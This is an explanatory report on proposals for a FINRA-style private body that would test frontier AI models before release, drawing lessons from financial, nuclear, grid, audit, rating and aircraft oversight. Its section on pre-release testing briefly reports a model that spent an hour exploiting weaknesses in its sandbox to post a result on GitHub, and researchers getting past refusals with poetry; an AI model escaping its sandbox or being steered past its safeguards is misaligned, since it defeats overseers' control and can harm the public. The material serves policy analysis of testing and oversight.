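# Delegated private standard-setting and pre-release testing of AI systems under public supervision

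## What a supervised private testing body is

A supervised private testing body is an organisation outside government that writes safety standards for the most capable AI models and tests those models before public release. A government agency approves its rules and can overturn its decisions, and the AI industry pays most of its costs. Several American proposals of 2026 describe such a body, mostly copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private regulator of American stockbrokers. None was operating in the United States in early December 2026, so anyone judging the idea has to rely on evidence from other industries, voluntary government testing and the wording of laws and bills.

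Supervised private testing is meant to address a shortage of government resources. Testing a frontier model takes specialists, a lot of computing power and access to the model, and governments are short of all three. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each law or proposal sets its own threshold, by computing power, revenue or test scores. In the United States, testing them falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department that was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The think tank IFP put CAISI's 2026 funds at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from a loan, and estimated that it would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns it. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a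 year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) leaves out the loan and puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes the loan and puts it at a little over a sixth.

More money alone would not give outside testers access to models. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies currently decide, release by release, who may see an unreleased model under a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was much better than earlier models at attacking software, yet according to IFP, the federal agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to it weeks after release. Independent researchers who test models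 on their own initiative risk losing access or facing legal threats, a problem that *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) traces through the earlier literature.

Developers, the companies that train the models and decide when to release them, have the staff, computers and access to test them, but they also have a product to sell. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that competition weakens even sincere promises, because a company that spends longer on safety releases later, loses customers and may lose the investors it needs for its next model. OpenAI cut the time it gave to safety testing before release. Anthropic dropped a guarantee about new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". On this argument, a rule has to bind all developers so that the careful ones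 are not put at a disadvantage.

### The chain of delegation

The legislature gives authority to a supervising agency, which delegates it to a private body that oversees developers. Reports and appeals go back up the same chain. American securities law has the most developed version of this arrangement, in the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, which covers FINRA and the stock exchanges.

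Congress gives the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) the power to register a private body, and the SEC must reject any applicant that fails the statute's requirements. Once registered, the body must enforce its rules against its members unless it has a reasonable justification or excuse, and the members must obey those rules.

The private body files each proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes it, takes comments and normally has 45 days to approve it or start proceedings against it, with a possible extension of another 45. If the SEC misses its deadlines, the rule counts as approved. Fee changes and interpretations of existing rules take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The SEC can also rewrite the private body's rules on its own initiative. When the body punishes a member, it must notify the SEC promptly, and the member has 30 days to ask for a review.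 The penalty stays in force in the meantime unless the SEC orders otherwise. The SEC may uphold, reduce or cancel the penalty, or send the case back, and a member who still objects can go to a federal court. After a hearing, the SEC can also censure the private body itself, suspend it for up to twelve months, revoke its registration or remove its officers.

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, applies this design to AI and would also have the supervising agency approve the body's budget and decide which developers the rules cover. The agency should decide coverage because it determines who bears the costs and who votes on the rules, and established companies would gain from deciding it themselves. The agency need not be the SEC. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, wrote that no other federal agency has explicit statutory authority to supervise bodies of this kind, but Thomas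 points to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which supervises a private regulator for the electricity grid. The SEC knows how to oversee a private regulator but has no means of judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

### Five arrangements under similar names

People who write about AI policy use "self-regulation", "standards" and "auditing" loosely, and quite different arrangements end up under the same few words.

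A supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry. Membership is compulsory, the industry pays, and a government agency can direct or veto what the body does. FINRA is the model case, and more than 3,000 brokerage firms belong to it because they cannot trade securities otherwise. The name "self-regulatory" causes confusion because it leaves out the supervisor. Kahn quotes a technology analyst, Nader Henein, who responded to the FINRA-style plan by saying that "self-regulation is not viable". As it stands, that objection applies to a body with no supervisor. To extend it to a supervised one, a critic would also have to show that the supervisor will be weak.

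A standards body has the narrower job of defining what to test and what counts as passing, and it can leave testing and punishment to others. In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses the name "Standards Body" for a larger organization that would also test models alongside federal agencies and national laboratories. That essay gave the FINRA comparison most of its publicity. Nguyen and colleagues would separate these jobs and their funding. The people who define "safe" would receive no company money, companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the tests. Building a test is a smaller job than setting a standard, because a test produces a score and someone still has to decide which score is too dangerous. For example, Scale AI published a benchmark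 for chemistry risks in October 2026 through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

Under the licensed-auditor model, the government licenses several private organisations and each developer hires one of them. According to Thomas, California's bill SB-813 would have a state commission set standards and license "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), and AI companies would have no direct part in writing the standards. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that competing licensed bodies write standards as well as audit, while the government periodically reviews their licences. Thomas compares this to having several SROs side by side. The worry is that developers will choose a lenient auditor.

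Direct government testing needs no private body. American regulators crash-test cars, share the data and prescribe safety standards. CAISI and the British institute test AI models but cannot prescribe safety standards. As Transformer points out, nobody at the AI companies or elsewhere in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

Finally, an industry can regulate itself without answering to any agency for how it does so. The Frontier Model Forum, which in April 2026 included every major frontier developer except xAI, coordinates risk management among its members but cannot make anyone join. American nuclear operators set up a similar body after the Three Mile Island accident, though a federal regulator also oversees their plants.

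### Powers and obligations

The label on a body matters less than what it can do to a developer. Six powers recur in the laws and proposals, here in rising order:

1. Receive access: examine a model before its release.
2. Publish findings: let customers, investors and officials know what the tests showed.
3. Set standards: define the tests and the pass marks.
4. Certify: declare that a model or a developer meets the standard.
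5. Fine or expel: punish a developer that breaks the rules, up to ending its membership.
6. Block a release: keep a model off the market until it passes.

The rest of this report uses this list to compare systems. A body can hold a power without holding the ones below it on the list, and it can lose a power it once had. CAISI still receives models from developers, but in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. How much a power matters also depends on its setting. Expulsion from a voluntary club causes a company some embarrassment, whereas a brokerage firm that FINRA expels is more or less out of business.

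An August 2026 essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, links the order of the powers to the American constitution, which limits how much governmental power a private body may exercise. The essay argues that more coercive functions need more public control. Private bodies could do the research, standard-setting, testing and auditing, but any decision that compels disclosure, punishes a developer or suspends a model should be made by a federal agency or take effect only after prompt agency review. Compelled disclosure belongs in that group because demanding a model from a company is a much stronger power than accepting one it hands over.

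Participation is voluntary if a developer can refuse without legal consequence, conditional if refusing means losing a benefit such as protection from lawsuits, insurance cover or government contracts, and mandatory if the law requires it. Hassabis would start with voluntary submission up to 30 days before release, then make a pass compulsory for the American market once the tests had been shown to work. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Kahn, accepted that this was pragmatic but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to compulsory testing.

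Conditional schemes lie in between, and how much pressure they put on a developer depends on how much it wants the benefit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that outside verification could lower a company's exposure to litigation. Thomas proposes that the federal government buy AI only from developers that follow approved standards, which would strongly influence a company with large federal contracts but have little effect on one without any.

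A law can require companies to use a private oversight body yet give that body little power over them. The draft Great American AI Act, as Transformer describes it, would require frontier companies to have a licensed auditor but leave them free to ignore the auditor's recommendations.

### What a pre-release test does

In a pre-release test, people from outside the company assess a model before the public or customers can use it. They follow an assessment protocol, which is a fixed set of tests, procedures and pass marks.

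Much of the work is measuring dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network or giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. Running through a list of questions is not enough, because performance depends heavily on scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work in steps. Testers have to try different set-ups to find the best the model can do. According to IFP, they then comb through hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it merely brute-forced an answer, or failed because the question was faulty.

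Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and testers try to get around the refusals, which can be very easy. Academics in Italy got bomb-related instructions from a model by using poetry, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

Testing for signs of deception or loss of control is different, because testers want to know what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was working in a sandbox, a closed environment without access to the wider internet. One of its instructions was to post a result on GitHub, and it spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the sandbox until it could. OpenAI paused deployment of the model and acknowledged that its existing evaluations had not captured risks of this kind.

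Thomas sketches how a test result could lead to a decision. If a model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, the developer must submit results from further tests. If those results are inadequate, the developer must add protections or hold the model back. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) would add "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a developer cannot pass by withholding information. Hassabis wants the testing body eventually to write held-out tests, kept secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass them. The value of a pass remains in dispute, and Nguyen and colleagues hold that frontier assessment has no settled science yet.

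### For and against delegation

The argument for using a private body rests on expertise, pay and speed. Much of what a tester needs to know is either a company secret or know-how that only insiders have, and a private body can hire or borrow those insiders. It can also afford them. Thomas uses a benchmark of roughly $1 million a year for a high-quality AI engineer, while IFP's cost model for CAISI assumes a salary of $195,200. A private body can also change its tests without waiting for Congress. If it worked like FINRA, small changes would take effect immediately and large ones within months.

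A government could in principle have all of this. Thomas concedes that Congress could exempt a public agency from federal pay scales and slow rulemaking procedures, but replies that in practice it does not. Britain has at least managed the staffing, though its institute cannot regulate anyone. FedScoop reported that Representative Jay Obernolte offered an amendment to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million, then withdrew it because the center's needs could not yet be known. The case for delegation therefore depends partly on how Congress usually acts, and it would weaken if that changed.

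The main argument against such a body is capture, in which the regulated industry comes to steer its regulator. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a form of capture that threatens testers, in which an evaluator depends on the companies it evaluates for revenue and its results gradually become uninformative. The standard example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated. Kahn cites a finding by SLCG Economic Consulting that FINRA labelled no brokerages "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to apply that label to high-risk firms, although SLCG counted at least 13 that qualified. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, and a slow first year does not prove capture, but it is what one would expect if FINRA were captured.

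FINRA has thousands of members, while an AI body might have a dozen, each rich and politically influential. Thomas acknowledges that this concentrates power, and proposes a board with a majority of independent members and a levy on providers of computing power, which would reduce any single developer's financial influence.

Closer government supervision is another remedy, but the Cato essay uses the history of the SEC to illustrate its drawback. From 1975, Congress gave the agency more and more say over the private regulators' rules and penalties, until self-regulation resembled federal administration. Some of these additions were justified, but together they brought back the approvals, appeals and delays that a private body was supposed to avoid.

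## 1938 to 2007: how private regulators in finance, nuclear power and electricity gained binding power

FINRA, the model for most of the AI proposals, grew out of a brokers' association whose membership was voluntary. Standards for the American electricity grid were voluntary for almost forty years, and the nuclear industry's private inspector still has no legal authority over the plants it inspects. These histories are relevant to AI because Hassabis and others want to begin with voluntary testing and make it compulsory later.

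### Finance

American investment bankers formed a trade association in 1912 and promised to raise standards in their business. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*, the association had no enforcement power, and many members preferred that. The Depression persuaded a few influential bankers that they needed legal backing. A 1933 New Deal statute gave legal force to codes that industries wrote for themselves. The bankers worked under theirs for about eighteen months before the Supreme Court struck down the statute in 1935.

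Administration officials then asked the SEC to enforce the bankers' code itself. The SEC preferred an independent private body under its supervision, and it worked with the bankers on a bill that became the Maloney Act of June 1938. The Act covered dealers who traded directly with one another instead of on a stock exchange. Their associations could register with the SEC, write rules and punish members who broke them. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered on 7 August 1939 and had 2,616 member firms by the end of the year. The drafters had expected several associations, perhaps one per region, but a second body did not register for another 36 years, and it dealt only with municipal bonds. This history is a poor precedent for the AI proposals that rely on competition between private regulators.

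Membership was voluntary in law, but staying out cost money. The Act let NASD forbid its members to give non-members the discounts that dealers gave one another, so non-members had to trade on the same terms as the general public. That pressure brought in most firms, and in 1962 about 4,750 of the 5,785 registered brokers and dealers belonged. The SEC later had to regulate the non-members itself, until 1983, when Congress required nearly every firm that deals with the public to join. No disaster prompted the requirement. In 2007 NASD merged with the arm of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated its member firms to form FINRA.

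Gruver (2026), in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, urges Congress to copy this model for AI. He expects customers to avoid AI products from outside the scheme, just as no investor would use a broker outside FINRA. The history doesn't support that expectation, since roughly a thousand firms operated outside NASD in 1962, and brokers belong to FINRA today because the law gives them little choice.

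A new FINRA rule usually goes through these steps, which FINRA sets out on its website:

1. A member firm, an investor, FINRA's staff or the SEC suggests a rule.
2. The staff draft it, estimate its economic effects and take it to advisory committees, including one for small firms.
3. FINRA's board either asks for public comment, usually for one or two months, or sends the draft straight to the SEC.
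4. The SEC's staff check the draft against securities law and may ask for changes. The SEC then publishes it for comment, generally for 21 days.
5. FINRA responds to the comments. If it changes the draft substantially, the board has to authorise the new version.
6. The SEC approves or rejects the rule.
7. FINRA announces the date on which the rule takes effect.

If the SEC opens proceedings against a rule instead of approving it, it has up to 240 days from publication to decide. A contested rule may therefore take most of a year after the board first sees it, which is slow for a technology that changes as fast as AI. However, the SEC can add or delete rules itself without waiting for FINRA.

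FINRA's staff investigate and bring charges before a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel a firm. The firm can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's internal appeals body, and then to the SEC and the courts. FINRA's own rules suspend most penalties while the SEC considers an appeal, though the statute does not require this. Expulsion was an exception until 2025, when FINRA changed its practice after a firm went to court to challenge FINRA's power to expel. According to PolicyRisk's *FINRA Pauses Broker Expulsions for SEC's Thorough Review Process* (2025), an expulsion no longer takes effect until the SEC has had a chance to review it. A firm facing another kind of immediate sanction now gets a short period in which to ask the SEC for a pause, as PolicyRisk's *FINRA gives brokers a fighting chance against instant bans* explains.

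Public governors outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board, and member firms elect some of the industry governors. Nguyen and colleagues report a worry about "composition drift", in which public governors acquire conflicts of interest and the majority stops protecting the public. FINRA spends more than $1 billion a year, most of which comes from fees on its members. It also collects fines, and the board decides separately how to use them, as FINRA (2026) shows for the previous year's fines. Compulsory membership limits the influence members gain by funding FINRA, because a broker that dislikes a decision can't threaten to take its fees elsewhere, as the issuer of a security could with a rating agency.

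### Nuclear power

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 threatened every company that owned a reactor, because the public was unlikely to tell careful operators from careless ones. A presidential commission told the industry to write and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to stricter government rules. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

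Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO since then. There are now 22, according to INPO's chapter in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects the plants. Most of INPO's budget of about $110 million comes from members' dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors each company has. Its board consists of its own chief executive and the heads of member companies, so the industry controls INPO far more tightly than brokers control FINRA. An advisory council of outsiders has no vote on the board.

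The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies and gave the fullest independent description of its ratings. About 20 people inspected each plant every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying data, two weeks at the plant and up to two more on the report. INPO then gave the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5, which meant a shutdown.

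Only the industry saw the grades. Once a year INPO's president met the chief executives in private and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1, about 40 per cent of the total. No plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

Besides avoiding embarrassment, companies with the best-graded plants paid less for cover from the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The insurer also required any company that left INPO to show that it had equivalent oversight. None had ever left, and the oil spill commission expected the insurer's board to discuss cancelling the cover of any that did. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry property insurance, so a dispute with INPO could threaten a company's ability to operate. INPO's strongest formal sanction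 is to suspend a company's membership, which would be a much smaller threat without the insurer.

INPO's best-known success also shows how much it needed the NRC. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the plant didn't shut until the NRC ordered it to in 1987. A panel that INPO had convened then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Elsewhere INPO managed with persuasion alone. In its first 15 years it convinced some companies to close plants or delay starting them until they had fixed particular safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

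Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined how the two bodies worked together in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). INPO had no legal authority over utilities, and its agreements with the NRC were not legally binding. NRC inspectors had to read INPO's reports at the plants, but they were not to keep copies or base regulatory action on them. Today, if INPO learns of a breach of federal rules that the company has not reported, it must make sure the NRC is told.

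This secrecy encourages plant staff to speak frankly, but it can also leave the public uninformed about safety problems. GAO found about a dozen cases in two years in which the NRC decided not to issue a public notice of a potential safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, but in 1982 the NRC had cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work. A government that supervises a private tester of AI might be tempted to cut back its own inspections for the same reason.

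Emergency shutdowns and radiation exposure at American reactors fell far below their 1980s levels, and INPO's chapter for the NRC reports that the typical plant's output is above 93 per cent of its capacity. It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused, because the NRC regulated the same plants throughout and owners earned more when their reactors kept running.

### Electricity

The organisation that writes standards for the American grid also began after an accident. A 1965 blackout across the Northeast led utilities to form the National Electric Reliability Council (NERC) in June 1968. Its successor, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, is also known as NERC. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) explains that the early council published voluntary criteria and relied on peer pressure and self-interest. Each utility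 had a reason to care about its neighbours' reliability, because a failure on one part of a connected grid can spread to the rest.

Competition strained this arrangement in the 1990s. A panel that NERC had set up concluded in 1997 that reliability standards had to be mandatory, and a government task force agreed. NERC redesigned itself on the model of the private regulators under the SEC, and its board approved draft legislation in February 1999. Several bills in Congress included the draft, but none passed.

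On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in eight US states and parts of Canada and cost about $10 billion. Trees had touched power lines, and operators lacked the tools and training to see what was happening and respond in time. Investigators found that companies' violations of NERC's voluntary standards had contributed directly to the blackout. NERC's president said in ElectricNet (2007) that voluntary guidelines had worked up to a point but "were not enough".

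Congress put NERC's language into the Energy Policy Act of August 2005 almost word for word. In July 2006 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certified NERC as the body to write and enforce the standards. NERC submitted 107 standards, and FERC approved an initial 83. They became enforceable on 18 June 2007, which Power Magazine's *Where Are We After 10 Years of Bulk Electric System Reliability Standards?* treats as the start of the mandatory era. The standards became binding less than four years after the blackout, largely because the preparation was already done. NERC had spent years on the legislation, and by April 2005 it had turned its old policies into 90 measurable standards, according to NERC. If a serious AI incident ever produces the same political momentum, Congress may well use whatever draft is most readily available.

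FERC can approve or reject NERC's standards but can't write them. NERC drafts a standard with industry experts, takes public comments and files it with FERC, which can approve it if it is fair and in the public interest. If FERC disapproves of any part, it must send the draft back to NERC. FERC can also order NERC to produce a standard on a particular problem and set a deadline. First and Faugust point out that FERC has often ordered new standards. By law, FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but not to NERC's view of how a standard would affect competition.

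A supervisor with little expertise in AI might find this version easier to operate than the SEC's, since it would only have to identify a problem and judge the industry's response. But an industry could answer an unwelcome order with a weak draft, and the supervisor could only send it back. FERC anticipated this at the start and, in its 2006 rule, warned NERC against compromises that reflected the "lowest common denominator" of industry practice.

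Six regional bodies audit companies for NERC and handle violations, and companies can appeal to FERC. The number of registered companies was around 1,400 for years and recently passed 1,800, mainly because FERC pushed NERC to register more wind and solar generators. According to the Federal Register, the legal maximum fine rose in January 2025 to $1,584,648 per violation per day, although NERC's guidelines cap it at about $1.29 million. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout. Electricity users fund NERC through charges that the law spreads among them, and FERC approves NERC's budget each year, so NERC does not depend on the goodwill of the companies it may fine.

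Contact between trees and power lines has not set off cascading failures across the grid since 2007. First and Faugust, both FERC lawyers, acknowledge that this could be due to the standards or to "sheer luck". Large blackouts still occurred in Florida in 2008 and the Southwest in 2011, partly because operators again did not know what was happening on their systems.

### What AI shares with these industries

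| | Finance: FINRA | Nuclear power: INPO | Electricity: NERC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Depression, for the 1938 Act; no disaster before compulsory membership | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Blackout of August 2003 |
| Years from voluntary to mandatory | 44 (1939 to 1983) | Still voluntary in law | 39 (1968 to 2007) |
| Who writes the rules | FINRA | INPO, with its members | NERC, with industry experts |
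| Who can change them | FINRA with SEC approval; the SEC can also add or delete rules itself | INPO; the NRC has separate rules of its own | NERC with FERC approval; FERC can order a change but not write it |
| Highest sanction | Expulsion, which ends a brokerage business | Suspension of membership, which puts insurance at risk | Fine of up to about $1.58 million per violation per day |

By number of firms, frontier AI looks most like nuclear power. A dozen chief executives could meet privately, and each has reason to fear an accident at another company. But nuclear operators share detailed information about their failures, and INPO forbids them to use it for competitive advantage. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an engineer lent by one developer to inspect another would see valuable secrets. The oil spill commission had the same doubt about copying INPO offshore, where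 companies use more varied technology than nuclear operators do. It also heard that oil executives would need assurance that joint safety work could not bring antitrust claims.

The commission's criticism of the American Petroleum Institute is a more direct warning for AI. The institute wrote technical standards that the government adopted as regulations, and it was also the oil industry's main lobbyist. Industry officials told the commission that the institute's safety standards had come to reflect what almost every operator could already achieve. INPO, by contrast, does not lobby for nuclear power. A body that wrote AI standards and also lobbied Congress for its members would have the same problem as the institute from the start.

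Inspecting an AI model is also a different job from inspecting a power plant. INPO's teams spent five or six weeks on a reactor that INPO had seen many times, and what they learned was still useful two years later. Hassabis would give testers up to 30 days with a model that perhaps nobody outside the company has used. The developer can change the model after release or replace it within months. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a certificate based on a single moment fails for systems that change between measurements. A testing body could also inspect the developer, whose security, procedures and incident handling change more slowly than its models. That would be closer to what INPO does, but it would not show whether a particular new model was dangerous.

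Agreed measures of failure are harder to replace. Engineers can count emergency shutdowns, radiation doses and customers without power, and they broadly agree that lower numbers are better. Those counts let INPO rank plants and let insurers set prices. AI has test scores, but models soon reach the top of many tests, and Nguyen and colleagues add that testers do not report the uncertainty in their results. A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities may mean that the model is safe or that the testers missed something. Testers also lack a long record of AI accidents against which to check the scores, and they could get one for the worst outcomes only if those outcomes occurred.

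The findings of AI tests can also be dangerous. A test might reveal a new way to attack computer networks, whereas FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was a national security asset in itself. An AI testing body would need to keep some results secret, as INPO does, and would need much stronger protection against spies because it would have early access to every leading developer's models. These measures would leave the public even less able to judge the tester than it is to judge INPO.

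Finally, each of these private bodies works alongside a federal agency that already has power over the companies. A broker has to register with the SEC, a reactor needs a licence from the NRC, and FERC has authority over anyone who owns, operates or uses the main grid. An American AI developer needs no federal licence to release a model, and no law requires it to carry insurance against what the model might do, so today it could leave an AI version of INPO and keep selling its models.

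## 2001 to 2019: failures of delegated oversight and an experiment on auditors

A law that requires inspection achieves little if the inspector has a reason to be lenient. Between 2001 and 2019, three American systems that relied on private checkers failed badly: company audits, credit ratings and aircraft certification. In 2009 and 2010, economists ran an experiment in India to test whether changing how auditors were hired, paid and checked would make them more honest.

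### Accounting

American auditors regulated themselves until 2002. The accountants' professional institute had written the rules for audits of listed companies since the 1930s, according to Pallais's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*. Every listed company needed an outside firm to check its accounts, but it chose and paid that firm itself.

Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts from investors, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while also earning consulting fees from Enron, so a dispute could have cost it both its audit and consulting fees. WorldCom, a telecommunications company that Andersen also audited, collapsed in July 2002. By then, independent oversight of auditors had been developing for more than 30 years amid repeated corporate scandals, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*.

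Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a private non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It opened in January 2003 and had registered 598 audit firms by late October. The PCAOB writes the standards for audits of public companies, inspects and investigates audit firms, and punishes violations. The SEC appoints its members, can remove them, and approves its budget and rules, as the SEC's investor guide *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB)* explains. The PCAOB's position under the SEC closely resembles FINRA's, but the PCAOB is not a self-regulatory organisation, as the Center for Audit Quality's *Regulation 101* (2021) points out.

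The PCAOB is also protected from the audit firms it inspects because they do not fund it. After the SEC approves its annual budget, the PCAOB charges publicly traded companies and investment companies an "accounting support fee", according to the SEC Historical Society. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* notes that brokers now pay too, and that a company that refuses to pay faces legal action.

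The reform left the original conflict of interest in place, because companies still choose and pay their auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that three former SEC chairmen had asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not do so. The Act did restrict the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. The PCAOB is best understood as a second check on auditors, who still have a reason to please their clients.

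### Credit ratings

A credit-rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Under the issuer-pays model, the company or bank that sells a security chooses the agency and pays for the rating. The seller can show the same bundle of loans to several agencies, ask each for a preliminary rating and hire the most generous one, a practice known as rating shopping. A strict agency can lose business this way even if nobody bribes or threatens anyone. WatersTechnology's *'Issuer-Pays' Rating Model Draws Fire* quotes testimony in which Jerome Fons, a former managing director at Moody's, put much of the blame for the ratings failure on rating shopping and the issuer-pays model.

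The most notorious ratings were for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A bank built a CDO by pooling loans or bonds and dividing them into slices, called tranches, which took losses in a fixed order. The safest tranches usually received the top rating, AAA. In 2007 and 2008 the agencies downgraded thousands of these and similar securities, some by as many as ten grades.

Several researchers have tried to measure how much of this was due to the agencies' incentives. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found that tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if issuers had picked the most favourable agency. Tranches rated only by Standard & Poor's did worse than those rated only by Moody's or only by Fitch. But more than 80 per cent of tranches had two or three ratings, which left less room for issuers to shop for ratings. The study also blamed statistical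 models that failed to allow for many borrowers defaulting together in a bad economy.

Duflo and colleagues cite two comparisons that test the effect of incentives more directly. John Griffin and Dragon Tang compared two teams inside a single rating agency. One team issued the original CDO ratings and had business to win, while the other monitored the securities afterwards. The monitoring team was more accurate, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. If the ratings team had followed the monitoring team's procedures, about a fifth of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's key criteria. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

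There is therefore good evidence that ratings were inflated, but a new payment system would not necessarily have made them accurate. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that shopping for ratings inflated them but argues that banning issuer payment would not be enough. An honest agency with a bad model of housing defaults would still have given bad ratings. Similarly, an independent AI tester using a poor test would still produce unreliable results.

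In 2008 New York's attorney general addressed ratings shopping directly with a modest reform, an agreement with the rating agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings upfront. An agency could then collect a fee even if the issuer disliked the result, but the issuer still chose which agency to ask next time.

### Aircraft

Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, so Boeing could not choose a more lenient regulator there. However, the FAA delegates much of this work to manufacturers' employees. At Boeing, these "authorized representatives" decided on the FAA's behalf whether designs met its rules.

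The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Boeing was under heavy financial pressure to compete with a new Airbus model. The MAX had larger engines that affected how it handled, so Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

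The fullest account of what Boeing withheld is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, during which the committee received about 600,000 pages of records. They found that Boeing had concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this test, and no rule required it to.

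The authorized representatives did not close this gap. In 2013 one of them agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid stricter certification and more pilot training. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, both of which later contributed to the crashes. Boeing did not adequately resolve them, and the representative did not report them to the FAA. The investigators also found cases, involving Boeing aircraft generally, in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts.

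In 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that its employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf were independent enough, and the FAA was still trying to address concerns about undue pressure on them. FAA engineers also struggled to balance certification work with overseeing Boeing. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations remain open.

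In December 2020, Congress passed the bipartisan Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General’s Second Report* (2021) traces the act to the committee's inquiry. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and prohibits supervisors from interfering with their work. Congress kept delegation, and two months later the inspector general still doubted that the FAA could spot the next serious problem at Boeing.

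### The Gujarat experiment

None of these cases shows what would have happened under different rules. Duflo and colleagues tested that in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, with the help of the state's pollution regulator.

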